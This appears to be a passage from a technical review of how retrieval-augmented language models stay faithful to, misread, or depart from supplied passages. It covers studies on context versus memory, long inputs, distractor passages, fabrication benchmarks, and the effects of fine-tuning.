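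In *FACTUM*, a study of citations, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite pattern for feed-forward layers. They had two small Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents, and examined the moment when the model wrote the number of the document it was citing. Feed-forward layers added more to the vector for correct citations than for wrong ones. Dassen and colleagues suggest that parametric knowledge can help confirm what the model has read. This is also a correlation, and a citation number is a different kind of output from a fact, but the result still counts against a simple rule that more feed-forward activity means less faithful writing.

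#### Removing one sentence at a time

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use a test like Bouke's, but with the same model that wrote the response. They delete one sentence of the context at a time and measure how much the model's probabilities change at each word, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with nothing in common. The response depended most on the sentence whose removal caused the largest total change. For the answer "A mosquito has two wings", that sentence mentions "a pair of wings", and removing it changed the probabilities most at the word "two".

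This measurement is causal, unlike an attention score, because the deletion itself changes the probabilities. It can also reveal reliance on memory that is hidden when the passage and the model agree. If no deletion makes much difference, Li and colleagues conclude that the model answered from memory or that the passages were irrelevant. But if two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may change little, even though the model is using them.

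Li and colleagues applied the same comparison to individual components and found that the attention heads most sensitive to the key sentence were mostly in the higher layers. Middle and higher feed-forward layers also reacted strongly. If a component's output changes when a sentence is removed, that component can't be supplying only stored facts, which helps explain why *ReDeEP* and *FACTUM* could reach such different results.

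They also used these components to reduce errors in Qwen2 7B. When one of the five most sensitive heads or layers pushed the prediction away from the response's wording, they scaled it down to about 70% of its strength. On 200 HotpotQA questions, this reduced the rate of answers that contradicted the right answer, even though the passage contained it, from 13.4% to 8.2%. Scaling down random components reduced the rate only to 12.7%. This is causal evidence that the chosen components affect such errors, but the improvement is only about ten questions.

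#### The response as a source

Each word a model generates also depends on what it has already written. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, traced the score of each generated word back through the network to the earlier words that contributed to it. Unfaithful parts of a response drew more on the response's earlier text and less on the supplied context. They suggest that the model treats a factual phrase as if it were connecting text, which only has to fit what came before. "Open to visitors" would be an example, since it naturally follows "and it is". This is a correlation, though, and a model may have to rely more on its own text when the passage gives it little to draw on.

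### Can a model's internal state reveal a conflict?

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* looks for signs of a conflict before the model writes anything. The researchers gave models pairs of statements, one that agreed with the model's knowledge and one that contradicted it, and recorded the resulting vectors. The vectors for the two kinds of statement formed separate clusters, generally more clearly in later layers. Irrelevant text blurred the separation.

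They then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the vector and predicts whether the statement conflicts with the model's stored knowledge. The training examples came from a collection of facts before and after an edit. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right 97% of the time on new examples from that collection, 87% on *FaithEval* and 82% on altered passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

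The probe's accuracy shows that the vectors contain information related to the conflict, but not that the model uses this information when it generates a response. The probe may also be detecting implausible statements rather than the conflict itself, since an edited fact is usually false and often sounds odd. Dubanowska and colleagues point to a similar problem with an earlier probe for truth, whose accuracy dropped to chance when the test sentences contained negations.

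*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses the probe to mark conflicting statements in the passage, then trains the model to attend more to them. Llama's word-overlap score on *FaithEval* was 74.4 with this probe, 61.7 without one and 60.3 with a probe that guessed at random, so accurate marking improved the score. But accuracy peaked when training put modest weight on attention to the conflicting statements. With more weight, attention to them kept rising but accuracy fell, presumably because the model had less attention left for the question and the rest of the passage.

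### When the passage is wrong

*FaithEval* gives a model credit for answering, in line with its source, that wood is magnetic. This is a reasonable test of faithfulness to the source, but few users would want the answer. GPT-4o did not follow about half of the false texts, which would be a serious fault in a help desk that must apply the current returns policy but an advantage in a search engine that sometimes retrieves nonsense.

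We can work out when stronger *context reliance*, following the passage instead of memory when they disagree, makes answers more accurate. Among questions on which the two disagree, let p be the share for which the passage is right, m the share for which memory is right, and r the share for which the model follows the passage. If the model follows right and wrong passages equally often, then

accuracy = r × p + (1 − r) × m

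For a well-kept company manual, p might be 0.9 and m 0.05. Raising r from 0.5 to 1 then increases accuracy from 47.5% to 90%. For a careless web search about well-known facts, p might be 0.3 and m 0.6, and the same change reduces accuracy from 45% to 30%. Responses become more faithful in both cases. Fine-tuning can change r, and so can decoding methods that strengthen the passage's influence, but neither makes the passage more likely to be right.

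Elchafei and colleagues found the same trade-off. On hard HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o mini's answers scored 0.61 for word overlap with the right answer in mixed mode, compared with 0.41 in strict mode and 0.43 without retrieval. Using both sources was best on average, but it worsened the answers to about 30% of questions. For example, when asked about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" from memory but "Bosnian" when it also had the retrieved text. *InterpDetect* (2025) describes a related bias, in which models rely on the retrieved text as a shortcut even when their own knowledge would add something useful.

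A model could do better than any fixed r if it followed the passage mainly when the passage was right, but it would need some way to tell whether it was. It can also report a disagreement instead of settling it. When instructed to look for conflicts, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported them for more than 93% of the inconsistent contexts in *FaithEval*, which contained both versions. *FaithEval* also reports that the same instruction lowered accuracy on ordinary, consistent passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

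## Why do models misread or miss evidence that is in front of them?

A generator can depart from a passage even when its memory holds no competing answer. For example, it could get the invented Harwick lighthouse wrong in several ways:

- It misses the relevant sentence. The construction date is on page 40 of a long history of the coast, and the generator replies that the text gives no date.
- It mixes up similar records. The input covers both lighthouses, and the generator gives Harwick the Penmarrow date, 1902. The near-identical guesthouses in the booking experiments invite the same error.
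- It drops a qualification. The passage reads "Guidebooks wrongly date the tower to 1874", and the response gives 1874 as the date.
- It fails to combine facts. One passage dates the lighthouse to 1884, and another puts its first electric lamp 40 years later. Asked when the lamp became electric, the generator answers 1884 instead of 1924.

Long inputs and lookalike passages both seem to make such errors more common, and researchers have tried to measure the two effects separately.

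### Length without missing evidence

Models may do worse on long inputs because they fail to find the relevant part. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough to explain the drop in performance. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite both, and counted the recitation as correct only if every character matched.

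The table shows the results for two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each cell gives the score first without essays, then with 30,000 tokens of essays.

| Task | Llama: correct answers | Llama: exact recitations | Mistral: correct answers | Mistral: exact recitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 of 50 listed numbers | 96% → 11% | 100% → 83% | 68% → 2% | 100% → 99% |
| School mathematics | 88% → 76% | 99% → 89% | 71% → 36% | 95% → 85% |
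| Multiple-choice questions | 63% → 39% | 97% → 97% | 54% → 34% | 97% → 69% |
| Writing code | 57% → 10% | 100% → 89% | 35% → 0% | 82% → 91% |

The models didn't always recite perfectly, so the clearest cases are those where recitation stayed accurate. Llama could still copy out 97% of the multiple-choice problems but answered far fewer of them correctly. Mistral recited almost every list of numbers but could add up hardly any of them.

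To reduce distraction, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example, the problem sets x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, a model correctly restated that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't work out x3.

Du and colleagues also put all the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence came directly before the question. Accuracy still fell by 7 to 20 percentage points. They call this drop similar to the one that occurred when the spaces separated the evidence from the question. That is true of Llama's multiple-choice results, where the drops were 19 and 20 points, but on other tasks, placing the evidence next to the question helped a great deal. Mistral's loss in mathematics, for example, shrank from 30 points to 8.

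In another test, they blocked the models' attention to the filler, and accuracy still fell by 8 to 50 points. Neither test isolates length completely. The evidence is still far from the question when the filler is blocked, and the 30,000 spaces left after moving the evidence can draw some attention. But users face both problems with longer inputs anyway.

#### Larger models

Du and colleagues report drops of 13.9% to 85%, but that range doesn't describe all five models they tested. The 85-point drop is Llama's on adding numbers. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.0 only with blank spaces, and didn't test whether they could recite the evidence. These three models lost at most 11 points on nearly every task, and Gemini improved at mathematics. The exception is Claude's score on multiple-choice questions, which fell from 82% to 15%. Guessing among four options would give 25%,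 so Claude probably often failed to answer in the required form.

#### Task performance and faithfulness

The study measures task performance, and only some of the errors it counts are unfaithful to the evidence. A wrong sum is unfaithful because it contradicts the list of numbers. A wrong multiple-choice answer may just reflect missing knowledge, since the evidence there is only a description of the problem. A program that doesn't run contains no claim about a source.

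The results support keeping inputs short to improve task performance, particularly with small models. On faithfulness, they show that a small model can contradict evidence it can copy word for word. There is little sign of this in the larger models, since GPT-4o and Gemini added the numbers perfectly at every length. A developer therefore can't convert the drops in performance into rates of unfaithful responses.

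#### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues' remedy is to have the model first copy out the relevant evidence, then answer from a new, shorter prompt that contains only that evidence and the question. When the input included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy in mathematics from 36% to 67%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on two question-answering tests with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

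The method depends on accurate copying. Du and colleagues note that open models did worse with it on the question-answering tests because they failed to copy the right documents. If the copy omits the word "wrongly" from the sentence about guidebooks, the model can't recover it from the second prompt. However, an ordinary program can check whether each recited sentence appears in the source, which is much easier than checking a paraphrased answer.

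### Position and similar text

Models often use information at the start or end of an input more reliably than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including the Chinese flagship models DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.1 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro. They placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of other text, with 50 problems per condition.

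The other text mattered as much as the position. When it consisted of solved problems, three of the four flagship models did about equally well in the middle and at the end, even at 64,000 tokens. When it consisted of unanswered problems, all four did much worse in the middle. With only 8,000 tokens, their accuracy fell from 98–100% at the end to 44–78% in the middle.

Surrounding a problem with ordinary prose had little effect on most of the five older models. One of them, MiMo-v2-Flash, lost 88 points when the problem was in the middle of 64,000 tokens of solved problems, but did slightly better in that position when the surrounding text was news and encyclopedia articles. Across the older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because the answers are often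 small whole numbers, but the difference suggests that the models frequently solved the wrong problem or copied its answer.

This test moves the question along with its evidence, so part of the difficulty is knowing which problem to answer. A RAG system normally puts the user's question in a fixed place, so the results are better evidence about how models mix up similar items than about how they overlook a sentence.

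Other results also suggest that similarity matters. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that Claude was no worse at looking up facts in the middle of its context window, even when the window was 97.5% full. Each of those facts had a unique combination of drug, target and laboratory test. By contrast, *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes a test in which the same request recurs several times in a conversation and the model has to reproduce one particular reply, so the wording of the request can't identify the right one.

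Training can reduce the position effect. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B, an open model, through extra training on long texts. At first, the model assigned unusually low probability to the right answer when the relevant text was 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. This weakness shrank as training continued.

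### Distracting passages

A RAG generator rarely receives random filler. Its other passages come from the same search as the right one, so they tend to resemble it. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how misleading such a passage is by giving it to a model on its own, with an instruction to abstain if it doesn't contain the answer:

distracting effect = 1 − p(abstain | question, passage)

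The passage doesn't contain the right answer, so a model that follows the instruction would always abstain and the score would be 0. A model may answer from memory, so a high score doesn't prove that the passage misled it. To check, the researchers tested how adding such passages to the gold passage, which contains the right answer, affected the accuracy of seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Adding a passage with a score below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Adding one with a score above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points, and even the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

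In one example, Falcon-3-3B, a small model, dropped a qualification when asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage links the song to *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage, which a language model wrote for the experiment, reports a popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* but adds that this is "not actually correct". Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, which is unfaithful to both passages.

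A model can become less accurate without becoming less faithful to its sources. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) changed one document in a set that contained enough information to answer a medical question. Accuracy fell from 35.09% to 22.81% with a conflicting document and to 24.56% with an adversarial one. These percentages match 20, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 57, so the test may have been very small. If a document gives a different answer, a model that repeats that answer is faithful to that document, even though it contradicts another.

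Useful passages can also distract a model. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) reports cases in which the model answered correctly when given any one of the passages alone, but incorrectly when given all of them together. A selector that scores passages one at a time can't detect this problem.

#### Better search, worse distractors

Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were the most distracting, and that adding a reranker made them more so. Presumably the shared names and topics that lead a search system to rank a passage highly also lead a generator to look for its answer there. This supports the earlier suspicion that a better selector makes its remaining mistakes more convincing.

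*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on three sets of questions. With the stronger retrievers, the top ten passages for more than 60% of questions included at least one with a distracting effect above 0.8.

They also tested whether changing the order of passages helps. With one relevant passage among four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 79.0% to 82.7% of questions correctly, depending on where the relevant passage was. Replacing one weak distractor with a strong one lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average. But when they arranged the top five passages from real search results to suit each model's positional bias, accuracy was not significantly different from a random order. Their explanation is that the top results include both the relevant passages and the worst distractors, so moving them to a favoured position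 increases the influence of both.

These inputs had only five or ten passages, and the models date from 2024. For similar systems, removing a strong distractor is likely to help more than putting the passages in a better order.

### Fabrication and combining facts in longer inputs

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) measured how models behave as a collection of realistic documents grows. Its test, RIKER, starts with a database of invented people, properties and companies. A program then fills in templates to produce leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Because the documents are generated from known facts, the program can score answers without a human or language-model judge.

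About a tenth of the questions are traps. They ask about a person or company that isn't in the documents, or about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The *fabrication rate* is the share of traps for which the model gives a specific answer instead of saying that the information is missing. Such an answer is an unsupported addition, though the model may have taken it from another lease.

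Roig tested 33 models with 32,000 tokens of documents, 24 of them with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000. A follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), used more questions and reported each model's lowest fabrication rate across four temperature settings, which control how random the output is. The table gives both sets of results.

| Model | First study: 32K | 128K | 200K | Follow-up: 32K | 128K | 200K |
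|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 7.9% | – | 1.2% | 3.2% | – |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8% | 15.8% | 24.1% | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 20.0% | 24.5% | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 35.2% | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.4% | 47.1% | 48.9% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
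| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | 22.9% | 78.6% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |

In the first study, seven of the eleven models tested at every length fabricated less at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000. This was probably due to chance, since the shortest test had only about 11 trap questions. Roig suspected the same of Qwen3-Next's drop from 40.9% to 9.6%. In the follow-up, all eleven models fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, although Qwen3-4B's increase was less than one percentage point.

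Some models held up at 128,000 tokens. Of the 26 that the follow-up tested at that length, seven fabricated less than at 32,000, and the rates for MiniMax M2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose by only about one percentage point. Four of the seven were among the weakest models overall and may have replied "unknown" more often. A good result at one length also doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. The rate for GLM-4.7, a strong model, fell from 16.3% at 32,000 tokens to 10.4% at 128,000, but jumped to 46.7% at 200,000.

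Finding facts and declining to invent them also turned out to be separate abilities. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air each answered about 90% of questions about a single document correctly, but Llama fabricated answers to 49.5% of the trap questions and GLM to 3.4%.

Longer inputs reduced accuracy most on questions that require several documents, such as how many leases a landlord has. In the first study, Qwen3-Next's accuracy on these questions fell from 92.6% at 32,000 tokens to 59.6% at 200,000, while its accuracy on single-document questions fell only from 91.4% to 88.8%. Length may not be the only cause, because the number of leases also rose from 10 to 60, which can mean more records to find and count. If the model misses one lease, its total is wrong even if it read all the others correctly.

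All of these are open-weight models from 2025 or earlier. The best models of 2026 rarely invented evidence in *HALC-Bench*'s long inputs.

### How many passages should the selector supply?

Supplying more passages raises the chance that the right one is included, but it also gives the generator a longer input with more distractors. Let h be the probability that the right passage is included, and a the probability that the response is faithful to that passage when it is included. The share of responses that are faithful to the right passage is h × a. The values of h and a below are invented.

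| Passages supplied | h | a | Faithful to the right passage (h × a) | Right passage supplied but not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.552 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.712 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.740 | 0.120 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.686 | 0.194 |

Ten passages give the best result here. Going from ten to thirty raises h by about 2% but lowers a by about 9%, so their product falls. Even with ten, the generator departs from a correct passage two and a half times as often as with one, and a developer who looks only at the total would not notice this.

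Cuconasu and colleagues also found that, with a reranker, the share of questions with at least one relevant passage soon stopped rising as they supplied more passages, while the proportion of irrelevant passages kept growing. They conclude that supplying more than about ten passages isn't worthwhile for simple factual questions.

The fall in *a* is less certain and depends on the generator. In the *MTRAG* conversations, adding retrieved passages to the approved ones didn't measurably lower faithfulness. Questions that need several facts can justify a much longer input, because a short one may leave out part of the evidence. Banerjee and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave more correct answers with 200 chunks than with 4, but fewer answers with complete citations.

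## What does training teach a generator about using its source?

A generator's tendency to add to a passage or rely on memory instead comes partly from its training examples. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example responses, a stage called *instruction tuning* when the examples cover many kinds of requests. Many models then go through a stage that rewards preferred or correct responses. Each stage can change how closely the model follows a passage.

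### Why imitation rewards unsupported words

Each fine-tuning example for a grounded generator contains a conversation, a passage and a *reference response*, which a person or another model wrote. The usual method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the model's weights to make the reference response as probable as possible. In the earlier notation, it minimises

loss = −log p(y₁ | x, z) − log p(y₂ | x, z, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, z, y₁, y₂) − …

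Each word of the reference response contributes one term to the likelihood that training maximises, and no term depends on whether the passage supports the word. Systems that train the selector and the generator together usually maximise the same kind of likelihood.

Suppose the reference response for the Harwick passage is "It was built in 1884, and it is open to visitors". A partly trained generator gives "1884" a probability of 0.9, because the year is in the passage, and gives "open" a probability of 0.2. The two words add 0.11 and 1.61 to the loss. Training raises the score of each reference word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the word's probability, so it raises the score of "open" eight times as much as that of "1884". Because the passage doesn't mention visitors, the generator reduces this part of the loss mainly by learning facts about lighthouses or a general habit of adding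 such remarks.

If six out of ten reference responses add an unsupported remark after the date, the loss is lowest when the generator gives such a remark a probability of 0.6. A generator that perfectly matched its training data would therefore add unsupported remarks as often as they appear in that data, even if the selector always chose the right source.

### The 2022 audit

Dziri and colleagues measured how often reference responses in dialogue datasets go beyond the source. Two linguists compared 200 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia with the source sentence each writer had chosen. They judged 19.7% entirely unsupported and 42.3% partly unsupported, or 62.0% in total. Crowdworkers who labelled 4,000 replies put the total at 74.4%. The linguists' totals for two other datasets, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, were 66.5% and 63.9%.

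The linguists also labelled 200 replies from each of three models fine-tuned on Wizard of Wikipedia. GPT-2 is a general language model from 2019. DoHA uses separate attention for the passage and the conversation, and CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with control features that steer it towards supported replies. The remaining replies in each row were too vague to judge.

| Source of the reply | Entirely unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total unsupported | Supported but uncooperative | Supported and cooperative |
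|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human wizards | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 7.1% | 12.7% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% | 19.5% |

GPT-2 did much worse than the people it imitated, and its share of entirely unsupported replies was more than three times theirs. DoHA's total was only 6.5 percentage points above the human total, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of 200.

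CTRL had by far the lowest total, but 42.0% of its replies were supported but didn't fit the conversation. Most of these copied much or all of the source without adapting it to what the other person had said. CTRL produced fewer replies that were both supported and cooperative than the human wizards did. On the other two datasets, its share of unsupported replies was about the same as the humans'.

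Imitation alone would not raise GPT-2's rate from 62% to 81%. Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes, which they did not test. One is that a model in training is always given the correct earlier words, but in use it has to continue from its own errors. They also suspect nucleus sampling, the method they used to choose each word. With their threshold of 0.6, it draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.6. If an unsupported continuation has a probability of 0.62 and a supported one 0.38, this method always picks the unsupported one. It could therefore make unsupported continuations nearly universal where they were already common.

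#### Should opinions count as unsupported?

About half of the unsupported human replies (50.9%) revealed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. Dziri and colleagues counted these as unsupported because they cannot be traced to the source. Excluding them all would reduce the unsupported share from 62% to about 30%, although some of them may also contain unsupported facts.

A remark such as "that sounds exciting" contains no claim that a passage could support, so it is hard to call it an unsupported addition. Statements about the speaker's own life are claims, but people normally make them in conversation, and they may well be true.

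Personal remarks are a problem when a model learns to imitate them. When asked in one test whether it had considered becoming a paramedic, a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia replied that it was a nurse and that being in the hospital could be tiring. Such remarks therefore make poor reference responses for a chatbot, even though counting them exaggerates how often the human wizards added facts of their own.

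### Correcting the reference responses

In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) tested whether better reference responses produce a more faithful model. Ten trained crowdworkers went through 5,649 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia and edited 84.7% of the wizards' replies. They removed unsupported material, restated the source in their own words, and had the wizard admit ignorance when the source didn't answer the question.

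In one conversation, the wizard had claimed to love surfing. The edited reply explains that the speaker is a bot and can't surf, then describes how surfers ride a wave towards the shore. The source doesn't mention a bot either, but the statement is true of the system that will learn from the reply. Three other workers checked 500 edited replies and judged 94.4% faithful by majority vote. The reported figure for the original dataset is 20.9%.

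They then trained T5, a Google language model, on each dataset. Three people rated each of 200 replies from each version. The last three rows of the table are scores from 1 to 4, given only to faithful replies.

| Measure | Trained on the original replies | Trained on the edited replies |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported replies | 55.8% | 23.2% |
| Cooperativeness | 2.97 | 3.63 |
| Engagement | 1.72 | 2.33 |
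| Use of its own words | 1.95 | 2.43 |

Training on the edited dataset more than halved the rate of unsupported replies, even though the dataset was about a third as large. The model and the training objective were the same, so the drop is strong evidence that reference responses affect faithfulness. The improvement carried over to conversations from other datasets. On TopicalChat, the version trained on *FaithDial* was somewhat less cooperative, but it gave unsupported replies 41.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for a version trained on TopicalChat itself.

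Another result fits the likelihood argument. Training T5 on the original replies but skipping examples with a high loss reduced its rate of unsupported replies from 55.8% to 42.5%. We would expect this if unsupported words are harder to predict from the passage and so tend to produce a high loss.

Training on cleaner replies did not solve the problem. Only 5.6% of the edited replies were unfaithful, but the model trained on them was unfaithful about four times as often. The researchers' automatic detector missed most of these errors and estimated the model's rate of unfaithful replies at 4.3%. The detector was trained on the same edited replies, so it may have responded partly to their style.

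The results for T5 also weaken the idea that models generally amplify the faults in their data. Of the original replies, 71.4% were classed as unsupported, but T5 trained on them gave unsupported replies only 55.8% of the time. GPT-2's 81.2% may therefore reflect the weaknesses of that model and its sampling method as much as any general effect of training on flawed replies.

### Context-parametric inversion

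Today's generators learn from much broader collections of instructions and responses. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek et al., 2024) found that this training makes a model follow supplied text more closely only at first, even though many of the instructions come with a text to work from.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TULU, a general instruction dataset, and repeatedly measured its reliance on context during training. The tests used passages that contradict well-known facts. In one, an earthquake in 2030 leads the Afghan government to move the capital from Kabul to Herat, and the model has to name the capital. In another test, the model has to end the phrase "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

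Context reliance rose from 30% to 60% early in training, then fell to about 35%, while the model's average score on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading kept improving. Goyal and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and with two other instruction datasets. Telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the fall.

During instruction tuning, Llama lost most of an early gain in its reliance on context but still ended slightly above its starting point. A developer who stops training when the standard scores peak would miss the point at which the model followed its sources best.

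#### Passages the model doesn't need

Goyal and colleagues first ruled out two simple explanations for why models rely less on the passage as fine-tuning continues. They removed the 5% of examples that mention countries or their capitals from Alpaca, an instruction dataset, but reliance on altered passages about capitals still fell. The fall therefore wasn't caused by the model learning new facts during fine-tuning and preferring them to the passage. Nor was it caused by too few examples including a text. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples do, but reliance also fell when they trained on those alone, or on SQuAD, in which every answer appears word for word in the passage.

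The effect of training depended on whether the model needed the passage to predict the answer. One training example might ask when the Harwick lighthouse was built, and another when the Eiffel Tower was completed, with a passage that gives 1889. Both passages contain the answer, but a model can predict "1889" from memory. When the researchers removed the quarter of examples whose responses were easiest to predict without the passage, context reliance barely fell. The same filter also prevented the fall on SQuAD.

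The early words of a reference response can also let the model predict the rest without the source passage. If an instruction asks for the five top scorers from a country named in the passage, the first player's name reveals the country. The model can then predict the other four names without using the passage.

Reliance on the passage rises before it falls because of how each example changes the model. Only the passage helps with the Harwick answer, so training on that example increases the weight the model gives to passages. For the Eiffel Tower, memory at first favours the right answer more strongly than the passage does, so giving more weight to memory reduces the loss. The size of each change is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The probabilities below are invented.

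| Stage of training | p for Harwick | Push towards the passage | p for the Eiffel Tower | Push towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Late | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Early in training, the Harwick example affects the model more than the Eiffel Tower example does. Once the model reads passages like the Harwick one well, that example has little further effect, and the Eiffel Tower example makes the model rely more on memory again.

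Goyal and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with one attention head behaves this way under simplifying assumptions. In Llama 2 7B, average attention to the context also rose and then fell during fine-tuning. They don't claim that this shift in attention caused the change in the model's answers, since attention is harder to interpret in a deep network.

If the explanation is right, adding passages that contradict the model's memory should help, because relying on memory then increases the loss. The researchers expanded Alpaca by 10% with such passages. The model then relied more on context for altered biographies, which resembled the added passages, but not for the famous quotations. Its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. The model seems to have learned to follow one kind of altered passage without becoming more faithful to instructions and sources in general.

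### The effect of the chat format

Instruction tuning can also make a model miss text that doesn't conflict with its memory. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked eight open models about a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text. The sentence was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the team tested each one before and after its developer's instruction tuning. Most missed more of the sentence after tuning, even though they had become better at following instructions.

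Much of this loss disappeared when the researchers removed the *chat template*, the set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Llama 2 13B Chat reproduced 92.1% of the sentence's key words with the template and 95.8% without it. The tuned models could therefore still find the sentence, but were less likely to do so in the chat format. The same loss could affect a RAG system that puts its passages in the user's turn.

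With the template in place, the attention heads that Wang and colleagues examined gave less weight to the user's text and more to the assistant's. Increasing the weight on the user's text raised the Llama model's recall to 93.8%. This recovered only part of the loss, so attention may not be the whole explanation. The same change slightly lowered the model's score on a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic.

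Wang and colleagues trace the bias to training examples whose responses barely depend on what the user supplied. They scored each example by how strongly its response attended to the user's text. At their chosen cut-off, only 10–23% of the instructions in three popular datasets counted as dependent on that text. The exact shares mean little, since a stricter cut-off reduces them to 4–11%.

They also tried marking the dependent examples with a special token during training and adding the same token to every test question. For Llama 2 7B trained on one of the datasets, recall of the hidden sentence rose from 34% to 70%, but its general helpfulness score fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. Most of the other eight combinations of model and dataset showed smaller gains in reading the context, and the helpfulness score rose in six of the eight.

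### When training makes a model depend on its passages

*Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) found that fine-tuning can also make models rely more on context. The researchers trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight sentences of background written by another model. These sentences supported the right answer in one version of the training data and came from questions on a different subject in another.

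The researchers then tested the models on new questions with supporting sentences, no sentences, or sentences that pointed towards a wrong answer. The table shows the average accuracy of three of the models.

| Model | Sentences in the test | Before fine-tuning | Trained with irrelevant sentences | Trained with supporting sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Supporting | 60.7% | 47.7% | 73.8% |
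| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 23.4% | 28.6% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Misleading | 15.3% | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supporting | 82.2% | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 50.0% | 54.4% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Misleading | 34.6% | 39.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Supporting | 85.4% | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 63.5% | 64.7% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Misleading | 36.9% | 43.0% | 28.5% |

Models trained with supporting sentences did best when the test also supplied such sentences, and worst when it supplied none or misleading ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this pattern context addiction. Their explanation is that training puts less pressure on a model to store information in its weights when the input already contains it.

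When given no sentences, the 0.6B and 4B models scored about the same as before fine-tuning, so they mostly just didn't gain the knowledge that the other training added. Only the 14B model clearly got worse. The evidence that the models came to rely more on context is stronger, because accuracy with misleading sentences fell 6 to 14 points below its starting level in all five models.

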